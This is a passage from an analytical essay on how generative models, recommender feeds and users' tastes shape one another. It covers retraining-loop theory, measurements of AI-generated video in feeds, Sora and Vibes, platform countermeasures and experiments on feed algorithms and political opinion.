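In the first round the rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. Selection multiplies the odds of restoration against cooking by e^(5 × 0.2), or 2.72. The odds were 1 to 1, so they become 2.72 to 1, and restoration's share rises from 50% to 73%. Preferences then move a tenth of the way towards the new mix:

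0.9 × (0.6, 0.4) + 0.1 × (0.73, 0.27) = (0.613, 0.387)

In the second round the reward gap is 0.226, so selection multiplies the odds by e^(5 × 0.226), or 3.10. The odds become 8.42 to 1, which gives restoration an 89% share, and preferences move to (0.641, 0.359).

| Round | Restoration's share of output | Users' interest in restoration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 89% | 0.64 |
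| 3 | 97% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.74 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 0.84 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 0.95 |

If users start at (0.4, 0.6) instead, every number is mirrored and cooking takes over. If they start at exactly (0.5, 0.5), nothing changes, but even a tiny shift in either direction starts the same process.

The content changes much faster than people's preferences. By the third round, cooking content has nearly disappeared, while interest in restoration has risen only from 0.60 to 0.67. If a company waited for a visible shift in preferences before acting, its generator would already have almost stopped producing the alternative.

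Changing tastes contributed little to the takeover. With preferences fixed at (0.6, 0.4), restoration would have reached 88% after two rounds instead of 89%. In this example, changing tastes matter mainly afterwards, when people who once wanted some cooking come to want almost none.

### When changing tastes change the winner

In other cases the preference rule determines which item survives. Suppose the generator starts with 90% restoration, perhaps because its creators had plenty of restoration footage, but users slightly prefer cooking, with w = (0.45, 0.55). The other numbers stay the same.

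| Round | Restoration's share if tastes are fixed | Restoration's share if tastes adapt | Adapting users' interest in restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 77% | 83% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 67% | 86% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 42% | 97% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 6% | almost 100% | 0.78 |

If users' tastes are fixed, their picks gradually correct the generator and cooking comes to dominate. If their tastes adapt, two rounds of mostly restoration content are enough to turn a slight preference for cooking into a slight preference for restoration, and selection then favours restoration.

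The outcome depends on how quickly people adapt. If β is 0.01 instead of 0.1, cooking wins again, because users' picks reduce restoration's share before their tastes change much. To predict which item will survive, an analyst needs to estimate β, which isn't possible from a log of picks alone.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

Wei and colleagues prove two results about training on picks alone. The first is that retraining leaves the generator's output unchanged only if every item it still makes has the same reward, because otherwise selection would favour some items over others. A generator that makes only one item always meets this condition, so for each item in the stock there is an equilibrium in which the generator makes only that item.

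The second result gives conditions under which the loop must end at a particular item. For items with no features in common, such as restoration and cooking, the conditions are that the item starts with more than 87.5% of the output (or a higher share if users choose weakly or from few options) and that users' preference lies within 0.25 of its features. The combined share of all other items then shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. With τ = 5 and very many options, this share falls by at least nine-tenths each round.

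These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. In the hand-worked example with an even start, restoration began with only half of the output, and users' preference did not come within 0.25 of its features until the ninth round, when cooking already made up fewer than one in a million videos. The theorem guarantees that an established winner stays established, but it is less informative about how the winner emerges.

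The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that any item with even a slight edge under users' current preferences eventually dominates. The 90% example is a counterexample, because cooking had the edge at the start but vanished.

Items with identical features always tie, so they can survive together, as tied items do when tastes are fixed. A platform could therefore be locked in even with thousands of different files in circulation, if the files differ only in ways that don't affect users' choices.

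### What reference data changes

Every round includes reference data regardless of what users pick, so no item in that data can disappear completely. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, the loop has a single equilibrium and converges to it from any starting point.

The proof compares two copies of the loop that begin in different states. The distance between them is the difference between their output mixes plus a weighted difference between their users' preferences. If every round reduces this distance by at least a fixed proportion, the two copies must end up in the same place. Two things can push them apart. Selection can magnify a difference between the mixes, by a factor of at most L_p, and a difference between preferences can lead users to pick different things, by a factor of at most L_w. Only the synthetic part of the training data passes these differences on,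 so a small enough η brings the copies together. The condition is

η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

with L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ × e^(4τ).

Both constants grow extremely fast with τ. At τ = 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109, so η must be below 0.0028, or roughly one curated output in 357 training examples. At τ = 5, the value in the paper's experiments, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion, which is less generated content than any company would use in a retraining loop.

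The bound is very loose because it assumes the worst case at every step. For comparison, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, studied the same kind of loop with noisy, varied users whose tastes do not change. They prove that the loop has a single equilibrium whenever η is below 1/K. This means the share of synthetic data must be below 50% when users choose between two options and below 25% when they choose between four, however strongly users favour one option over another. They also show that, without reference data, even a small error in the rewards can change where the loop ends.

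A calculation for the two-item case shows roughly where the true limit lies. With very many options and reference data that is half restoration and half cooking, there is only one equilibrium if

η ≤ 2 / (2 + τ)

This allows up to 67% synthetic data at τ = 1 and 29% at τ = 5. Above the limit, the loop's outcome again depends on its starting state. The next table shows the result at τ = 5 for users who initially favour one kind of video.

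| Synthetic share η | Final share of restoration if users first lean towards restoration | If they first lean towards cooking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

If tastes were fixed in this two-item case, any amount of reference data would give a single equilibrium. When tastes adapt, a company that adds 50% reference data avoids total lock-in, but its users' initial preferences still determine which kind of video ends up with nearly three-quarters of the feed. The possible end points do not depend on β, so people who adapt slowly reach the same ones, but later.

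### The experiments

Wei and colleagues tested the model mainly on CIFAR-10. In each round the generator made 10,000 pictures, simulated users selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the generator on a set of 5,000 that combined selected and real pictures in the chosen proportion. The output of a separate classifier served as the pictures' features. The main runs lasted 20 rounds, with τ = 5, β = 0.01 and effectively unlimited options.

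When the simulated users began by wanting only planes and training used no real pictures, planes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95%. When users began by wanting only cats, cats came to dominate instead. When real pictures, spread evenly over the classes, made up 90% of each training set, the output stayed close to an even mix in both cases. When half the pictures were real, planes levelled off at around 50%.

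Other generators behaved similarly. With DDPM, an older type of image generator, the share of planes reached between 58% and 59% after ten rounds in each of three runs. With the language model GPT-2, trained on news articles, the share of sport rose above 90% in ten rounds when users initially wanted only sport.

These runs are a useful test of whether real neural networks, with all their training errors, follow the broad pattern of the equations, but a weak test of what is new in the model. At β = 0.01, about 82% of users' initial preference remains after 20 rounds, so the runs come close to the fixed-preference case. The simulated users also began with a complete preference for one class, so no run tracked a mild preference as it grew stronger.

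In the clearest test of adaptation, raising β to 0.3 had the opposite effect, and planes took over more slowly. The early output was still a mixture of all ten classes, so it diluted users' preference for planes until planes became common enough to restore it.

The runs with 90% real pictures do not confirm the uniqueness theorem either, although the paper presents them as consistent with it. Their η of 0.1 is about a billion times the theorem's limit. The two outputs looked alike because nine-tenths of the training data was the same. The preferences were still far apart, with one group mostly wanting planes and the other mostly wanting cats. The whole loop reaches equilibrium only when the preferences settle too, which would take hundreds of rounds with β = 0.01.

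The half-and-half run may have more than one end point. For ten classes with no features in common, the equations at η = 0.5 and τ = 5 have an equilibrium with about 50% planes, another with about 50% cats, and one with an even mix.

The generators also didn't always change as the equations predict. At τ = 1, the large-K formula predicts that planes will pass 90% within about five rounds, but the trained generator stayed close to balanced. At τ = 5, it predicts 94% planes after a single round. The equations assume that each new generator reproduces its training mix exactly, which real training doesn't achieve. The experiment also kept half of all candidates, which is weaker selection than the formula's single pick from a very large number. The equations therefore predict the direction of change better than its speed.

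### Choosing the reference data

If reference data determines where the loop settles, a company can choose it deliberately. Wei and colleagues propose a method for keeping particular kinds of content above a minimum share at the lowest collection cost. The cost per round is

J = (1 − η) × N × (average cost of one reference example)

where N is the number of training examples in a round. Some examples are much dearer than others, such as text in a language with few speakers.

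Predicting the exact equilibrium for every possible mix would be difficult, so the method plans for the worst case. Suppose that a company wants frogs to make up at least 8% of its output, and half of each training set is reference data. In the worst case, users never pick a frog. The reference half must then supply the whole 8%, so 16% of it must be frogs. For classes with no features in common, the rule is

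required share of the reference data = minimum share / (1 − η)

The method calculates these shares for many values of η, fills any remaining space in the reference data with the lowest-cost content, and picks the η that minimizes total cost.

In the main test, users initially wanted only planes, and the researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output. They set the costs themselves, at 1 for a plane or a car and between 25 and 30 for the four protected classes. The table compares the results after 20 rounds of using the designed mix with those of using reference data spread evenly over all ten classes.

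| Reference data | η | Cost per example | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0.50 | 16.4 | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Even mix | 0.20 | 16.4 | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Designed mix | 0.67 | 26.8 | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The designed mix met all four minimums and cost a third less than the more expensive even mix. The cheaper even mix cost slightly less than the designed mix but met none of the minimums. An even mix with η between 0.20 and 0.50 might also have met all four for well under 65,600, but the researchers don't report testing one, so the saving is probably smaller than a third.

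Most of the cost is unavoidable under the worst-case rule, because four classes each make up 8% of the 5,000 examples, and those 400 examples per class cost 44,000 in total. Raising η from 0.20 to 0.67 in the designed mix lowers the cost by only about 5%, because it removes only pictures of cars, which are cheap.

The minimum shares do not depend on the uniqueness theorem, so they can hold at η = 0.67, which is far outside the theorem's range. If a third of every training set is reference data and 24.3% of that data is frogs, then frogs make up at least 8% of the training set in every round, whatever users pick and however their tastes change. The guarantee does depend on the generator reproducing the mix of its training data.

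The researchers wanted world news to make up at least 15% of GPT-2's output, but with an even mix the model reached only about 37.5% of the level that the theory predicted. To compensate, they raised the target in the calculation to 40%. The designed mix still produced only 14.0% world news, at a cost of 26,250 per round. An even mix with the same η produced 12% at a cost of 19,688. A company using this method would have to measure its generator's output and adjust the mix, instead of relying on the calculation.

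### What the model leaves out about people

All of the users are simulated, and the researchers chose τ and β instead of estimating them from real behaviour. The preference rule only moves people towards the average output, so the model leaves out boredom, reactions against a feed and outside influences, such as learning about cooking from a friend. The paper outlines variations in which people respond less strongly to content far from their tastes, or respond to individual outputs at random, but it leaves their stability for later work. People still move towards what they see in each of these variations.

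In the model, users' preferences move towards what the generator makes, whatever they choose to watch. Someone who skips every gossip video drifts towards gossip at the same rate as someone who watches them all. On a real platform, a person's feed depends partly on their choices, and their preferences probably depend on what they pay attention to as well as what they are shown.

Using a single preference for everybody can also hide disagreement. Suppose that half of users want only restoration, half want only cooking, and the generator starts with 60% restoration. The average preference is (0.5, 0.5), the same as if every user were indifferent. In the model, the output stays at 60% for one round, then the average preference shifts towards restoration, and restoration takes over. If the two groups picked separately, each would choose its favourite almost every time, and with τ = 5 and very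 many options, restoration would fall back to just over 50% in the first round. Wei and colleagues sketch a version with separate groups but do not analyse its long-run outcome. All groups in that version adapt to the same generator, so the disagreement that keeps the mix balanced could gradually disappear.

A steady supply of outside information might seem likely to prevent lock-in. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, show that it may not be enough. In their model, people try to estimate some fact about the world. Each person keeps making independent observations, and also consults a language model that learns from everyone's current beliefs. People treat the model's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own beliefs twice. Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the language model gives to each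 person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that people give to the model's. The group becomes permanently confident in a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Below it, the group's belief converges on the truth. Like the limit on η, this threshold applies to how strongly the loop's output feeds back into it.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a language model. In one run, opinions on a political question started in two camps and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the researchers found that the range of concepts in users' messages narrowed abruptly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed narrower, though in some cases it widened over time. The drop is suggestive, but it does not show that anyone's beliefs changed, because a release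 can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for.

Wei and colleagues' analysis also covers only one generator, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that linked generators can make each other worse for their users. A company that takes its reference data from the open web may therefore be using data shaped by another company's feedback loop.

### A single equilibrium and the people in it

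If the loop has only one equilibrium, where it ends doesn't depend on where it starts, including what users wanted at the start. Suppose that the generator makes restoration and gossip videos, and 80% of the reference data is gossip. Let η = 0.2 and τ = 5, with very many options. The loop then has one equilibrium, in which 84% of the output is gossip. It ends there even if every user initially wanted only restoration videos. If the company had used reference data that was 80% restoration, the same users would have ended with 84% restoration.

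In both cases, users' preferences end up matching the output, as they do when the loop trains on picks alone. If users were then asked whether the feed suits their tastes, their answers would mostly reflect which reference data the company had bought.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their steering method can protect any kind of content, that someone could use it to filter out particular content, and that companies should be open about what they choose to preserve. Openness would let users object, but the equations represent only what people pick and what they come to like. They have no term for objections, or for what people would approve of after learning that the reference data had decided the result.

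## Measuring generated content in real feeds

In the model by Wei and colleagues, generated content reaches people through a feed, and people's choices train the next generator. Real feeds clearly contain generated content, though outsiders have measured the amount only in small samples. There is much less evidence that users' choices train the generators.

### Counts from new accounts and search results

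The most widely quoted figures come from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. For its *AI Slop Report*, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in 2025 and went through the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. It classed 104 (21%) as AI-generated, although none of the first 16 were. It also classed 165 (33%) as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video. Brainrot is often, but not always, AI-generated, so the 33% is not a count of generated content.

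Kapwing ran a similar test on TikTok in May 2026. In its *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, 294 of the first 500 videos on a new account (59%) were "AI slop", the company's term for careless, low-quality generated content distributed to collect views or sway opinion. Kapwing also checked 10,742 other videos, which it took from TikTok's pages for popular hashtags rather than from a feed. The subtitle of Constantin's (2026) article *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* mistakenly attributes the finding about new accounts to the study of 10,742 videos, though her text separates the two samples.

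On the hashtag pages, slop made up 57% of the videos in the children's category and about a third in science, health and history, but under 2% in fitness, music and fashion. An overall figure for TikTok therefore depends heavily on which subjects the researchers sample.

Kapwing's 59% figure for TikTok comes from 500 videos shown to a single account. A feed chooses each video partly in response to what the user did with earlier ones, so a second account's result could differ by much more than the margin of error of about four percentage points that would apply to 500 videos drawn at random from everything TikTok shows new users. The comparison with YouTube is weaker still, because the two tests were seven months apart and the TikTok count included low-quality compilations with AI-written scripts. Kapwing's staff could also recognise only content that looked or sounded generated, so they would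 have counted a convincing AI video as human-made.

Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #health and #history, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, while on Instagram the researchers found only 13 such posts. They applied the same definition to both platforms, which makes the gap informative. However, the study measured search results rather than feeds, and its choice of hashtags may have raised the totals, since health and history were among the subjects with the most slop in Kapwing's later sample.

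### Why an established user sees something else

According to Kapwing, TikTok shows new accounts popular content for a broad audience, along with content suited to their location and language, until it learns what they like. Ines's feed, after years of restoration videos, could therefore contain far more generated content than a new account's, or almost none.

Stanusch and colleagues avoided personalised feeds because they expected people who engage with AI content to see more of it than people who avoid it. An average across users would hide that difference. For example, if generated videos made up 60% of the feed for a tenth of users and 5% for everybody else, the average would be 10.5%.

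Measuring a new account's feed can also change it. A researcher has to watch each video long enough to classify it, and videos that might be generated may be the hardest to classify. If the platform treats long viewing as a sign of interest, it may show the account more of them.

A better estimate would come from a random sample of existing users who agreed to share what their feeds showed them, much as participants did in the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues. Researchers could then report the share of generated videos separately for light and heavy users, measured both by videos shown and by time spent watching. A platform could do this with its own logs, but it would still need a reliable way to identify generated videos.

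### How many videos people make

Production figures are much larger than any of these samples, but they don't measure how much generated content appears in feeds. Kapwing reports that TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025. Without the total number of videos or data on views, we can't tell what share of TikTok's videos or views these account for.

In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimated how many AI videos people make each year so they could work out the videos' environmental impact. They recorded every public video they could find on the feed of Sora, OpenAI's video app, for 54 days between February and April 2026. The 3.3 million videos they found correspond to about 22 million a year. They added figures from a counter on the homepage of HeyGen, another video service, and from disclosures by six other providers. The total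 was about 6.2 billion videos a year, including 3.8 billion from xAI's Grok Imagine. Because the list of providers is incomplete, their model allows for up to 9.5 billion.

Most generated videos may never be watched in a feed, because people discard them, keep them private or use them at work. Even among uploads, generated content's share of videos can differ greatly from its share of views. If 30% of uploads were generated and each got a third as many views as a human-made video, generated content would receive 12.5% of views. A good ranking system could widen that gap, and one that overrated generated videos could reverse it.

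### Sora, a feed built for generated video

On most platforms, generated videos compete with human-made ones. But Sora and Meta's Vibes showed only generated video, so they came closest to the centrally generated feed in the retraining models.

OpenAI launched the Sora app in the United States and Canada on 30 September 2025, by invitation at first. Users could make videos from text prompts, insert themselves and their friends, and "remix" other people's videos. OpenAI stated in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that it was not optimising for time spent in the feed. By default, the feed favoured videos from people the user followed or interacted with, and videos it predicted would inspire the user to make something. Users could also adjust the feed with instructions in ordinary language, and the app periodically polled them about their wellbeing.

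OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists signals that the ranking might use, including views, likes, comments, remixes, requests to see less of something, the author's follower count, the user's approximate location and, unless the user has switched it off, their ChatGPT history. The system still learned from engagement, but OpenAI put more value on engagement that led to new videos.

That choice avoids rewarding passive watching, but it creates another loop. A video ranks well if it prompts imitations, and those imitations rank well if they prompt more. Suppose each video in a certain format leads to 0.8 new ones on average. One original then results in about five videos, counting itself, before the format dies out. If better placement in the feed raises the figure to 1.2, each generation of copies is 20% larger than the last until people tire of the format. This loop spreads videos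 that are easy to imitate, whether or not people are glad to have watched them.

In *Sora 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test for the product: most users looking back over six months should feel that their lives were better for using Sora than they would have been without it. If they didn't, he said, OpenAI would make significant changes, and it would withdraw the product if it couldn't fix the problem.

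OpenAI does not appear to have published a result, and it had little time to produce one. The app had been public for less than six months when Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported on 24 March that it would close. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April, and access for outside developers was due to end on 24 September.

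The reported reasons for the closure were mostly commercial. Axios pointed to Sora's heavy use of scarce computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the app cost roughly $1 million a day and that its users grew to about a million, then fell to about 500,000. Staff also worried that low-quality engagement videos would damage OpenAI's brand. The loss of half the users suggests that the novelty wore off, but it doesn't show how users who stayed or left would have judged their time on the app.

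Even with more time, the test would have needed careful design. If OpenAI had surveyed only the remaining 500,000 users and 60% had said that Sora improved their lives, that would have been 300,000 of the million people who used it at its peak. Under a majority rule, a slight benefit to 51% of users would also outweigh any amount of harm to the other 49%. Asking people to imagine their lives without an app is a poor substitute for comparing them with similar people who never had it.

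### Vibes

In 2025 Meta introduced Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos in its Meta AI app. Users can write prompts, remix clips and post the results to Instagram and Facebook (Particle.news, *Meta Debuts Vibes, an AI-Only Short-Video Feed Inside the Meta AI App*). Each clip appears with its original prompt, which makes it easier to imitate. At launch Meta relied partly on models from Midjourney, the image service that inspired Ferbach and colleagues' model of retraining.

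Meta said the Vibes feed would become more personalised over time, which implies that it learns from what users do. Meta did not identify the signals or their weights in that statement, so outsiders know less about Vibes' ranking than they knew about Sora's.

In early 2026 Meta began testing Vibes as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico, claiming "strong early traction", according to Social Media Today. Later in the year Creative Bloq's *Forget Instagram, Meta's new social media app swaps photos and reels* still listed it among Meta's experimental apps, so it had outlasted Sora by at least some months. Vibes is one of many such experiments, and Meta announced its twelfth new app of the year on 1 December (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta announces 12th new app of 2026*). It remains unknown whether many people use Vibes or would endorse the time they spend on it.

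### Whether users' choices train the generators

Engagement could influence what a video platform's generator makes. The platform could retrain the generator on its own popular outputs or, less directly, use views and likes to decide which human-made videos are good enough to train it on.

OpenAI's published accounts of Sora do not establish that it did either. The feed document lists engagement only as an input to ranking, and the launch post describes training on large-scale video data without mentioning engagement. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* comes a little closer, stating that the company's July 2026 image generator, Muse Image, "draws on Instagram for social context". This could simply mean that the system looks up posts when someone makes a request, which would not change the model.

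The most direct claim comes from *Why Sora failed* (2026), a competitor analysis by the investment research firm Sacra. It asserts that ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou train their video models on videos and engagement data from their own platforms. This is plausible, since each company owns both a large video platform and a leading generator. But the claim does not come from the companies themselves, and the analysis does not specify how they use the engagement data in training. Using it to filter out videos that nobody finished would have a much weaker effect than rewarding the generator for every extra minute of watch time.

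The fully closed loop is technically easy and commercially attractive, but no company has confirmed using it for a major video feed. The lack of confirmation isn't strong evidence against it, because companies disclose little about their training data. An auditor would have to ask whether any record of user behaviour affects which examples enter training, how heavily they are weighted, or which version of the generator the company releases.

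### When the ranking model prefers machine-written text

A ranking system can rank generated content higher even if users don't prefer it. Researchers call this source bias. To test for it, they have a language model rewrite a human-written text without changing its meaning, then check which version a ranking model places higher. Some ranking models that compare texts by meaning rank the machine-written version higher.

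*Source Echo Chamber* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2024) simulates how this could escalate in a recommender. It divides the process into a past phase dominated by human content, a present phase in which human and generated content coexist, and a future phase dominated by generated content. Generated items first enter the pool of candidates, then people's histories, and finally the data that trains the next recommender. The bias appeared in three datasets and grew as the loop continued.

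In principle, a small bias is enough for machine-generated items to fill most of a feed. Suppose every item has a human and a machine version that users like equally. In each round, the system shows the versions in proportion to their past clicks, but multiplies the machine version's odds by 1.22, the same advantage restoration videos had in the retraining example. The machine versions' share grows in the same way, from 55% in the first round to 88% after ten.

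The escalation in this example happens because the system counts clicks without adjusting for how often each version appeared. If it used clicks per showing instead, both versions would score the same in every round, and the machine versions would stay at 55%. A company can therefore stop the growth without removing the original bias.

Zhou and colleagues simulated recommenders that read text, so their results don't establish that TikTok or YouTube favours generated video, whose pictures, sound and viewing history all affect its ranking. Kapwing acknowledges a similar limit in its own results, since an outsider cannot tell whether slop fills a new feed because the algorithm favours it or because people upload so much of it. A platform could separate the two explanations by showing matched human and generated videos equally often to random groups of users, then comparing the ranking model's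 predictions with what the users did.

Language models can also introduce errors inside a recommender, for example when they summarise a user's tastes. Suppose a model reads Ines's history and wrongly describes her as a fan of home renovation. The feed shows her kitchen videos, she plays a few because they are at the top, and the model uses those plays as evidence for its next summary. Each new summary could add to the last one's mistake. Periodically rebuilding the summary from the original history, and giving less weight to plays of kitchen videos, would help catch the error.

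### What cheap variants do to creators

Even if no company retrains a generator on users' choices, creators respond to what does well, and being able to generate variants with little effort changes which ideas are worth trying.

Suppose a successful video earns $1,000 and an unsuccessful one earns nothing. A creator who spends $200 on filming needs at least a one-in-five chance of success to break even. If generating a video costs 50 cents, a chance of one in 2,000 is enough. Making a thousand variants, each with a one-in-1,000 chance, costs $500 and has a 63% chance of producing at least one success. It brings in $1,000 on average, so the creator profits on average even though almost every video fails.

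Testing a thousand variants of a video also takes up other people's time. If the platform tries each one on 200 viewers, that makes 200,000 showings, nearly all of them of videos that people don't want. If viewers' time limits the number of successes, creators will keep entering until the average profit is zero. If a success earns $1,000, that happens at five attempts per success when a video costs $200 to make, and at 2,000 attempts when it costs 50 cents.

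Stanusch and colleagues found that accounts specialising in automated production posted over 80% of the AI content in the researchers' TikTok search results, but only about 15% on Instagram. They cite the news site 404 Media, which calls this strategy a brute-force attack on the algorithm because creators keep trying variants until one works.

Once they have found a successful format, the biggest channels seem to profit more from repeating it than from flooding the platform with random attempts. Kapwing reports that the Indian channel Bandar Apna Dost, which shows a realistic monkey in human situations, had about 2.07 billion views from just over 500 videos, many of them variations on the same set-up. The South Korean channel Three Minutes Wisdom had 2.02 billion views from 140 videos, or about 14 million per video.

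Kapwing estimates that Bandar Apna Dost earns about $4.25 million a year. That is roughly $2 per thousand views and assumes that the channel receives advertising income, so the true figure could be much lower. Kapwing also selected channels that were already popular, so their earnings are a poor guide to what a typical producer earns. Still, a small chance of such income can be attractive. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* cites the journalist Max Read, who found that most producers live in middle-income countries, such as India, Kenya and Ukraine, where median wages are below what a channel could earn.

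The low price may not last. Sora was free to use at launch within limits, while OpenAI reportedly spent about $1 million a day on it. Coignion and colleagues recorded roughly 61,000 public videos a day, which works out to about $16 per public video, although the money also paid for private videos and for running the app. Creators would have less reason to make a thousand variants if they had to pay anything close to that, but cheaper models would weaken this effect.

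### Labels, filters and payment rules

By August 2026 most large platforms had responded to complaints about generated content. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists their measures, which affect different parts of the feedback loop.

| Platform | Measure | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | More labelling and user education | What viewers know about a video |
| Pinterest | A setting that limits AI content | What each user sees, if they choose it |
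| Snapchat | No recommendation of wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed | What everyone sees in that feed |
| YouTube | Less payment for AI-generated copies of other creators' work | What creators gain by copying |
| X | Limits on payment for AI-generated deepfakes | What creators gain by deceiving |
| Reddit | More enforcement against AI-generated spam | How much of it stays on the site |

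TikTok also lets users reduce the amount of AI content in their feeds, according to Kapwing. Such controls come closest to giving people what they want on reflection, because people can set them in a calm moment and leave them on. But many people never open their settings, so they still get the default feed.

Nearly all of these measures depend on knowing which videos are generated. Stanusch and colleagues found labels on only about half of the AI content in their TikTok results and 23% of it in their Instagram results. At the time, Instagram's website showed no AI labels, and TikTok accepted a disclosure buried in a long list of hashtags. Suppose a quarter of the videos in Ines's feed are generated and half of those are labelled. If she asks the platform to hide everything labelled, generated videos will still make up 14% of what remains.

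Stricter rules can make labelling less reliable. If a label reduces a creator's audience or income, honest creators lose out to those who don't label their AI content, unless the platform can detect it. Snapchat's rule applies only to videos made entirely by AI, so a creator might avoid it by adding a few seconds of real footage.

Payment rules avoid part of this problem if they target repetition instead of the use of AI. In July 2025 YouTube updated its guidelines to better identify mass-produced and repetitious content, whether a person or an AI made it. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, has argued that being 75% AI-generated instead of 5% doesn't make a video better or worse. Such a rule could reduce the earnings from a thousand near-identical videos without penalizing a careful history channel that uses an AI presenter. It also applies to people who make repetitive videos by hand. But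 it is hard to tell when a format has become repetition, since someone who posts videos of restoring an axe, a cleaver and then a saw is also making variants of something that did well.

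## Testing whether people have in fact changed

To find out whether Ines wants something different from what she wanted a year ago, researchers have to give similar people different feeds and then let them choose what to watch without recommendations. They can't tell from her viewing log or the number of generated videos in her feed.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose a platform picks 2,000 new users at random and gives them a feed full of restoration videos, while another 2,000 get a mixed feed. After three months, the first group spends 70% of its viewing time on restoration videos and the second spends 40%. Much of this gap could exist even if nobody's tastes had changed, because the first group had more restoration videos to choose from.

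The researchers then show everyone the same page of 40 videos in random order. All the videos are by creators neither group has seen before, because people might otherwise pick a video only because they recognise the channel. If the first group picks restoration 48% of the time and the second 42%, the six-point gap is evidence of a preference shift. Both groups then spend a month on the mixed feed and take the test again. If the gap falls to one point, most of the change was temporary, but if it is still five points, most of the change has lasted.

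None of the experiments below has all of these features. Most measure political attitudes with surveys, which at least separates what people think from what the system shows them.

### Turning a feed off and turning it on

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on a large study of Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users saw different political content and engaged less. As Milli and colleagues report, the researchers found no significant effect on affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party), measured between two weeks and three months after the start. Another experiment from the same election, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, substantially reduced what Facebook users saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups. These users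 also saw less uncivil content, but the researchers again found no effect on attitudes.

The experiment could show only what happens when ranking stops, because the people who moved to a chronological feed had already been using a ranked one. Its results therefore don't rule out that ranking affects what people think.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and half of that group were switched to the algorithmic one.

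Turning the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. People who switched to it supported Republican policy priorities by 4.7 percentage points more than people who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. An index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions, although that comparison included three times as many people.

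Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarisation. A statement from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, while political identities take much longer than a few weeks to change.

The accounts people follow may explain why turning the algorithm off did so little. Among users who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic one followed conservative accounts at the end, against 8.0% of those who stayed. In a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be nine percentage points higher for those who had switched. The algorithm had introduced people to accounts they chose to follow, and those accounts would stay in their feeds without it.

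The survey answers are good evidence that opinions changed, but it is unclear how firmly people held their new opinions. They might have kept them only because the accounts they had started following went on repeating them. If so, unfollowing those accounts could undo the change, but the experiment did not test this. The asymmetry may also be due to differences between the people who had chosen each feed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views barely changed.

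### Removing hostile posts

Affective polarisation can change within a week if researchers target the right content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 American users of X, recruited in July and August 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged posts with at least four of these features, which had made up about a tenth of what people saw.

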